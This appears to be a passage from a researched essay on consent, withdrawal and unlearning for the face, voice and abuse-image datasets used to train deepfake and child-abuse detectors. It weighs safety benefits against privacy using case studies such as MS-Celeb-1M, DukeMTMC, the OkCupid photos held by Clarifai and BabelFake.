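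BabelFake's test set includes about a fifth of the participants, or roughly 99 people, so removing one could slightly change a detector's score. Numbering each version of a test set lets two teams compare detectors fairly after a withdrawal, as long as both use the same version.

In the consent form, however, the team warns participants that it "cannot guarantee that previously distributed copies can be recalled or modified". This is consistent with the duty to delete, because a laboratory can be bound by contract to delete files and still fail to do so, for example if a student copied them to a laptop and then left the university.

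The published procedure includes no deadline for deletion and no check on whether recipients comply. The team could improve it with little effort by asking each laboratory to confirm deletion in writing within, say, 30 days, and withholding new versions from any that didn't. The procedure also doesn't cover models that recipients have already trained on the participant's clips.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

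Most older datasets have no record of who received a copy, so their builders can do little more than take down the download page. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied nearly 1,000 papers that cite three ethically problematic datasets for recognising faces or people. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two of the three datasets, had already withdrawn them.

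For DukeMTMC, a researcher at Duke University set up eight cameras to film about 2,000 students as they walked between classes. He took down the dataset's website and apologised after Harvey and the *Financial Times* investigated how the footage had spread, including to companies that supplied surveillance technology in China.

But the withdrawals didn't stop researchers from using either dataset. VentureBeat's *AI datasets are prone to mismanagement, study finds* reports that the team found newer, still publicly available datasets that contained all of the original material. Twenty repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, hosted models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Eighteen months after the withdrawals, more than 120 papers had used the withdrawn data.

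Most of the continued use of DukeMTMC has been through datasets derived from it. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) cites a count of more than 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, 116 of them through derived datasets. So most of those papers could still have been written even if every laboratory had deleted its copy of the original.

Harvey traced what happened to MS-Celeb-1M after Microsoft took down its website in 2019. The dataset reappeared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site, where people downloaded it hundreds of times. The organisers of a face-recognition competition supplied it to entrants as a 250-gigabyte file of cropped faces. Another team sorted some of the faces into four racial groups and released them as Racial Faces in the Wild. In November 2019, a Microsoft researcher posted a paper that had used MS-Celeb-1M for training,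 so the withdrawal hadn't ended the dataset's use inside the company.

Taking down a website can also remove the rules for using the data. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M prohibited anyone from passing on the dataset or any dataset made from it, but Peng and colleagues could find the licence only in an archived copy of the website. Someone who got the files from Academic Torrents might never have seen the prohibition or learned that Microsoft had withdrawn the data. A builder who withdraws a dataset should therefore keep its web page online, with the licence, the reason for the withdrawal and a request to delete copies.

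Withdrawing a dataset can stop people from using it if they know about the withdrawal. According to Biometric Update's account of a talk by Harvey, the organisers of a 2019 computer-vision event had planned to use DukeMTMC but switched to a dataset from China because DukeMTMC's legal position had become unclear.

These datasets were for recognition, but deepfake datasets spread in much the same way. If the makers of FaceForensics++ deleted a blogger's clip, RLDF would still contain the fakes made from it. The makers of a derived dataset could avoid this by publishing the software and a list of source clips instead of the fakes themselves. Anyone who wanted the fakes would have to generate them from the current version of the original dataset, which would no longer include the blogger's clip. This would take a lot of computing, and two laboratories might not get exactly the same fakes.

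### Three million dating photos

Deleting every copy of a photo does not change a model already trained on it. A company can also delete the model, as Clarifai, an American face-recognition company, says it has done.

In 2014, Clarifai's founder asked the dating site OkCupid for data after realising that it "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid's founders were investors in Clarifai. The site gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with location and demographic information, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The companies made no formal agreement, and OkCupid put no limits on how Clarifai could use the photos. OkCupid's privacy policy ruled out sharing users' data with a company like Clarifai, but the site didn't tell users or let them opt out.

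The FTC began investigating after a 2019 article in *The New York Times* and announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group, on 30 March 2026. On 7 April, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April, the company told Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had never shared the data with third parties.

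Clarifai held the photos for about 12 years. Nobody paid a fine, because the FTC can't impose one for this kind of violation. The FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. For 20 years, the settlement forbids OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their data practices. It doesn't require them to notify anyone, so a person whose photo was used to train the models may still not know.

The reported evidence that the models were deleted is Clarifai's own statement. The company didn't say how long it had used them, and The Next Web notes that nobody knows whether they survive elsewhere in some form, such as in models derived from them.

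The FTC has also required companies to delete models. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. Regulators can demand this when a company obtained all the photos improperly. Deleting a model would be a drastic response to one person withdrawing from a dataset of 496, because it would also discard what the model learned from the other 495.

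### Retraining and machine unlearning

The surest way to remove one person from a model is to retrain it from scratch without their data, because the new model can't learn from clips it never processed. Retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars, but most deepfake detectors are far smaller and cost less to retrain.

A builder can reduce the retraining needed after a withdrawal by planning for it in advance. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021 that developers divide the data into groups, train a separate model on each group, and combine the models' answers. If a builder put 500 participants into ten groups of 50 and one participant withdrew, the builder would have to retrain only one of the ten models. The builder would also have to limit face swaps to people in the same group, or one person's face would end up in the training data for several models. Each model learns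 from less data under this method, so the combined detector may be less accurate.

In approximate unlearning, a developer adjusts the finished model, instead of training a new one, to try to make it behave as if it had never seen the withdrawn clips. For example, the developer might train the model a little further to do worse on those clips, while also training it on other clips to preserve its general ability.

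To test unlearning, researchers usually give the model some clips it should have forgotten and some it was never trained on, then try to tell the two groups apart from its answers. If they can't, the unlearning may have worked. They can also compare the model with one retrained without the clips, but retraining for every request would make unlearning unnecessary.

Attempts to make trained models forget data, known as unlearning, have had mixed results. A 2023 NeurIPS competition attracted nearly 1,200 teams, who had to make a model that estimates people's ages from their faces forget part of its training data. Triantafillou and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best entries did better than earlier methods. But Hayes and colleagues showed the same year that common tests can make unlearning look safer than it is, because those tests use one general attack on all the examples. An attack designed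 for one particular example was better at detecting whether the model had seen it. A good average result therefore wouldn't much reassure a person who wants their own clip removed.

Unlearned material can also come back. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested language models that had been through unlearning with methods meant to preserve their other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of what they should have forgotten. When the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, as many people do to run them on cheaper computers, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had apparently changed the models so slightly that rounding the numbers undid much of it. This matters most for safety filters built on language models, which may have learned from people's posts and chats.

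The risk from leftover traces depends on the kind of model. An attacker might work out that a clip was in an ordinary detector's training data but would struggle to recover the face from the detector. The face-swapping networks published with FaceForensics++, however, can still generate the faces of the people they were trained on. The FaceForensics++ team could delete one person's networks without affecting the others, but could not delete the copies that other researchers have downloaded. A text-to-speech system trained only on the LJSpeech reader's voice would have nothing useful left if that voice were removed.

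Unlearning tests also measure only whether someone can detect or recover the data. A person may object to any use of their face to build the tool, as Kirkpatrick's argument about using people's features as raw material might lead them to do. Retraining without their data resolves that objection for the new model, but a model adjusted to forget them is still derived from one trained partly on their face.

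Developers often have to retrain detectors anyway to keep up with new faking software. They could leave withdrawn clips out of the next version and tell the person who asked for removal its release date. Customers who run the detector on their own computers would then need to replace the old version.

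## Weighing the defensive value against the claims of the people in the data

Removing someone from a dataset is slow and often incomplete, so builders need to decide beforehand whether to use people's data without asking. They often compare a large public benefit with a tiny loss to each person. That comparison nearly always favors scraping, because builders assume that the data helps and that nothing else would help as much.

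### Six questions, in order

A builder can test those assumptions by answering six questions before collecting anything:

1. Is the purpose specific?
2. Does the data measurably improve the tool?
3. Would consented or synthetic data do as well?
4. How grave is the intrusion, and how reversible?
5. Do the people who bear it also benefit?
6. Can they get out?

The weighing starts with a specific purpose, because nobody can measure whether data improves online safety in general. Andrews and colleagues recommend that builders write a purpose statement before collecting data and have other researchers review the statement. It covers why the builder wants the data, who may use it and for what. A builder who writes the statement afterwards can adjust it to fit whatever they collected.

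The Australian Federal Police (AFP) and Monash University asked adults for photographs of themselves as children so they could train software to find child abuse images. In *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse*, the police limited the tool to devices and websites already under investigation and ruled out using it to scour the internet.

Builders should have to show that the data helps, since they want it and can run the test. The test itself requires training on the data, but they can limit the intrusion by running a private trial on a small sample and deleting it afterwards. They should stop if the trial shows no gain, and use consented or synthetic data instead if it gives much the same gain.

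The question of whether an intrusion is necessary comes before the question of how serious it is, because builders who decide that an intrusion is slight will often stop looking for alternatives. Some acts, such as making sexual fakes of strangers, are bad enough to rule out immediately, however much they would improve detection. But most cases involve smaller intrusions on many people, and these still need to be justified.

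Whether the people in the data benefit from the tool affects how fair the burden on them is, but benefiting from it doesn't mean they consented. The option to withdraw their data is considered last because it can't justify taking data the builder didn't need. The builder still has to plan for withdrawals from the start by recording who appears in each clip.

A use can pass all six questions and still be illegal, for instance if the builder measures faces in Illinois without written releases.

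### Exempting safety work from consent

Some lawmakers and companies would let safety work skip most of this. The Texas legislature exempted AI that prevents or detects illegal activity from the state's consent rule for biometric data. In *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025), the Security Industry Association argues that requiring consent makes many security uses unworkable. An intruder, for example, is unlikely to agree to a face scan. The association also complains that the old law never defined "commercial purpose". Some suppliers therefore kept products or features out of Texas, and one county asked the attorney general what its school district's supplier could provide.

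Goldman argues that if Martell's suit against X had succeeded, websites could no longer have used PhotoDNA to block known abuse images, and those images would probably have spread further. He blames Illinois for legislating before anyone knew the full range of uses for biometric technology, and for relying too much on private lawsuits.

Both arguments mainly concern finished tools that scan anyone who appears in the content they check. A website can't ask everyone in every uploaded photograph for consent, but a builder choosing training data can usually ask someone. The Texas exemption covers development as well as deployment, so it is broader than these arguments justify.

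Goldman's worry also hasn't come true so far, since the judge dismissed Martell's complaint without relying on a safety exemption. A classifier that estimates a child's age from their face would be harder to defend than a hash of the whole picture, so a narrow exemption for running such tools may make sense.

Britain's planned defence for authorised testers is much narrower than the Texas exemption. It depends on who does the testing and what they do, so a company can't qualify just by describing its product as protective. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists legal barriers to testing among the reasons researchers have neglected AI-generated abuse images, which is a good argument for some exemption.

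### Asking people first

Segna and colleagues call BabelFake "consent-first". Besides respecting people's choices, asking first tells the builder whom to contact if something goes wrong.

Requiring companies to explain themselves to participants also helps regulators, because the companies then make promises that regulators can later enforce. Whitney and Norman point out that the FTC has mostly acted against improper data collection by showing that a company deceived people about it.

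The Australian project shows that even police with an urgent purpose can ask for consent first. The Port Stephens Examiner reported that Deputy Commissioner Lesa Gale told the public police didn't want to take children's pictures from the internet because those children hadn't consented. Contributors could also withdraw their photographs later. According to iTnews' *AFP, Monash Uni crowdsource images to train AI to detect child abuse*, the organisers hoped to collect at least 100,000 images in six months, but that target doesn't show that enough people would volunteer.

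Asking for consent costs money, and Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard on small research groups. They suggest that groups pool their resources in a consortium. A consortium seems well suited to deepfake detection, where many laboratories need similar recordings and already share datasets.

Consent can't be an absolute rule, though, because builders still have to test detectors on circulating fakes whose victims never agreed.

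### Using data without consent, under conditions

Some builders go ahead without consent but limit what they do. *NAMESAKES* (2026) describes a benchmark for checking whether image generators have memorised real people. It acknowledges that the people shown didn't explicitly agree, and gives these reasons for including them: they are public figures by Wikipedia's standards, the pictures were licensed for reuse, the purpose is protective, and the documentation restricts how others may use the data. The release also records where the pictures came from so that people can trace them and ask for them to be removed.

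The best reason for using famous people here is that a generator can memorise only people who were in its training data, so a volunteer who wasn't in that data would be useless for the test. This reason doesn't appear in a list of licences, and it doesn't apply to most training sets for deepfake detectors.

Conditions are useful only if they limit what can happen to the people in the data. At a minimum, a builder working without consent should give access only to researchers it has checked, keep any fakes it makes private, and have a removal process that reaches every copy. It should also publish its sources so that people can find out about the removal process and use it.

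Reddy and Das fall short of this with RLDF. They acknowledge in their documentation that nobody carried out a formal data protection impact assessment. Such an assessment might have led them to ask whether they needed two million new fakes of people who had not consented to the existing ones.

Keeping everything private doesn't always settle the matter either. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) describes a test of whether someone could adapt an image generator to reproduce a particular child. The researchers withheld a separate set of labelled children's faces to keep it from people who make abuse images. For the test, they used pictures from a celebrity child's social media profiles, believing at the time that the child's posts showed consent to the pictures being public. They now think that, ideally, they would have sought consent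 from both the child and a parent.

An adult who donated childhood photographs could agree to this kind of test for themselves. This would be a much bigger request than the one the Australian police made, since the generator would learn to produce images of the donor as a child, but someone might accept it.

### Where these positions run into trouble

Fraudsters can train on any voice they find without asking, so builders who wait for consent may fall behind. The danger is growing quickly. Mai and colleagues cite an Internet Watch Foundation count in which AI-generated child abuse videos increased by 26,385% between 2024 and 2025. But while attackers need the face or voice of the particular person they want to imitate, most detectors only need examples of what the attackers' software does, and builders can produce those by running the same software on volunteers. Recruiting volunteers takes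 time, so builders have reason to do it before an emergency.

Defenders who copy attackers' methods can also hurt the people they want to protect. *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ballin, Humphries and colleagues, 2025) describes how police in Queensland tried to catch abusers by using real abuse images from earlier cases to pass as members of dark web sites. More abusers saw the images as a result. Ballin and colleagues warn that survivors could find this highly distressing.

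**Volunteers may not resemble victims.** BabelFake's participants have a median age of 32, and 72% are White. None recorded in Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin. People who do paid webcam tasks may have little in common with pensioners whom fraudsters phone at home.

Scraped data isn't necessarily more representative. When Segna and colleagues trained (B)RAVEn on DeepSpeak's paid volunteers, its AUC differed by less than 0.016 between men and women and between White and non-White participants. After training on MAVOS-DD, which was collected without consent, the version using both sound and picture scored 0.758 on women and 0.722 on men. The two datasets differ in other ways, and these figures don't cover age. Still, a builder who finds that some groups are missing among volunteers can recruit them, as BabelFake's team tried to do with its quotas for sex.

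Data for detecting forgeries can also help people make better ones. *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* (2026) proposes a way to make paired training videos for better face swaps, and notes that the same pairs could train forgery detectors. The method would also remove the over-smoothed skin that often reveals a fake. *XPlainVerse* acknowledges that difficult examples and detectors' failures could help people make fakes that are harder to detect.

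A forger can learn as much from a volunteer's video as from a stranger's, so builders should restrict access to a dataset even when everyone in it has consented. They should also tell participants that forgers could use their data. When builders estimate how much a dataset improves detection, they should subtract the harm forgers could do with it, even though that harm is hard to quantify.

Any use can be labeled "safety." The Security Industry Association applies the Texas exemption to door access, cold cases, human trafficking and school security. Most of these aims are worthwhile, but together they cover much of what people use face recognition for.

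Face recognition used for security can harm people, as it did at the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to Whitney and Norman, the chain's system wrongly marked people in certain protected groups as more likely to commit crimes. Rite Aid had trained the system on footage from its shops without consent and gave customers no way to opt out. The FTC intervened only after the system had harmed people. A shop that bought such a system to prevent theft could probably claim the Texas exemption from consent.

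It is useful to check whether the stated purpose rules out any uses of the data. "Improving security" is too vague to rule out any, but "detecting cloned voices in calls to this bank, with all voiceprints deleted after two years" rules out recognising callers for advertising, and a regulator could tell if the bank violated those terms.

### Four cases

| Question | Politicians' speeches for a voice detector | Strangers' Flickr portraits | A survivor's abuse images | Creators who enrolled with YouTube |
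|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific purpose? | Yes, if it is to detect clones of those politicians | Only if the builder names the fakes and where the tool will run | Yes, finding abuse images that nobody has identified | Yes, finding fakes of them |
| Measurable gain? | Likely if the detector is tuned to one voice | Unknown | Likely, but outsiders can't easily check | Yes, the search needs a face to look for |
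| Would other data do? | Not for a tuned detector, but probably for a general one | Probably | Partly | No, but they agreed |
| How grave, how reversible? | Slight for copying, serious if clones escape | Moderate in private, serious once files spread | Very grave, even in private | Moderate, and YouTube can delete the data |
| Do they benefit? | Directly | Slightly | Sometimes | Directly |
| Can they get out? | Yes, if the builder keeps the data in-house | Rarely, because few know | Only if someone contacts them | Yes |
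| Result | Use official speeches privately and ask before cloning | Recruit volunteers unless a test shows they won't do | Train only where the images already are, and respect refusals | Go ahead, with a separate choice about voice |

The politicians are few and easy to contact, so the builder should at least tell them that their public speeches are being used. But giving them a veto would be a mistake, because a politician who hopes to dismiss an embarrassing recording as fake has a reason to block a tool that could show it is genuine.

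A builder may be able to avoid cloning people's voices. SpeechForensics, the detector that did best on BabelFake, learned only from genuine videos, by checking whether speech and lip movements match. This method doesn't work for phone calls, which have no video. A builder who needs cloned speech for a general detector can clone volunteers' voices.

The survivor's case is the hardest because the images are the most relevant data and using them is the gravest intrusion. Ballin and colleagues report that most outside uses are already "hands off" and "eyes off", meaning the images stay with the police and nobody outside an investigation looks at them. Survivors have seldom had any say in this. Monash University's *Handle with care* describes research based on interviews with 13 survivors and 11 professionals, and on 87 anonymous survey responses. In a joint statement, participants wrote that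 even lawful use of the images "can feel like a continuation of the original harm".

But survivors don't all want the same thing. Ballin and colleagues quote a lawyer for abused children who said that several clients would have welcomed police use of their images to track down abusers, and that being consulted would have given them a sense of control. In a report on survivors' experiences, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection recommends using classifiers alongside hash matching and human moderators. Some survivors would benefit directly, because a classifier could find images of them that aren't on any hash list.

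The Monash researchers recommend letting survivors opt in to being notified about how institutions use images of them. An organisation could use the same scheme to ask survivors whether it may train a classifier on those images. Leaving one survivor's pictures out of a large training set would probably change the classifier very little, so the organisation should respect a refusal. It shouldn't remove the hashes of those pictures from matching lists unless the survivor understands that websites might then stop blocking the pictures.

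Donated childhood photographs can replace some of the abuse images used in training, because software can learn from them to recognise children, though not to recognise abuse. If nobody has asked a survivor for consent, an organisation can defend training on images of them only if donated photographs and other substitutes have proved inadequate.

The creators who enrolled with YouTube raise the fewest difficulties, although their agreement doesn't cover the people in the background of other videos.

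### What 400 extra fakes would justify

Suppose again that adding scraped portraits raises the share of fakes a detector catches from 80% to 84%, or 400 more of every 10,000. Recruiting 70,000 volunteers instead, at the £6 each that BabelFake's participants received, would cost up to £420,000.

Whether that is expensive depends on how many fakes the tool encounters before its training data goes out of date. If that takes two years and volunteers' portraits work equally well, a small service that encounters 10,000 fakes a year would catch 800 more, at £525 each. A large platform that encounters a million a year would catch 80,000 more, at £5.25 each, so it would have very little justification for not asking people for permission.

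The real price may be much lower. Andrews and colleagues cite a dataset of 62,000 object photographs commissioned at $1.08 each. At that rate, 70,000 pictures would cost about $76,000, though portraits should cost more because the builder has to obtain and manage consent. The builder might also need fewer people. It could combine synthetic portraits with 12,000 real ones, as Jain and colleagues did. Recruiting those people at £6 each would cost £72,000, but the generator used to make the synthetic portraits would still depend on strangers' photographs.

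The figure of 400 extra fakes comes from comparing the detector's results with scraped portraits and with no new portraits, so it doesn't show how well the detector would do with the volunteers' portraits.

| Detection rate with volunteers' portraits | Extra fakes per 10,000 that only the scraped portraits would catch | What the builder should do |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0 | Recruit, sharing the cost with other laboratories if necessary |
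| 82% | 200 | Recruit, unless each missed fake does serious harm and more volunteers wouldn't close the gap |
| 80% | 400 | Consider scraping, with restricted access, no released fakes and working removal |

How long recruitment takes could also change the answer. If it took three months and the tool checked 10,000 fakes a month, the tool would miss 1,200 fakes that the scraped portraits would have helped it catch. The builder could reasonably wait if those were fake profile pictures. But if they were used to empty people's bank accounts, the builder might use the scraped portraits privately for three months and then retrain the detector without them.

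The builder could find out which row of the table applies by recruiting a few thousand volunteers and comparing their portraits with an equal number of scraped ones. Distinguishing 82% from 84% would require at least about 2,700 test fakes.
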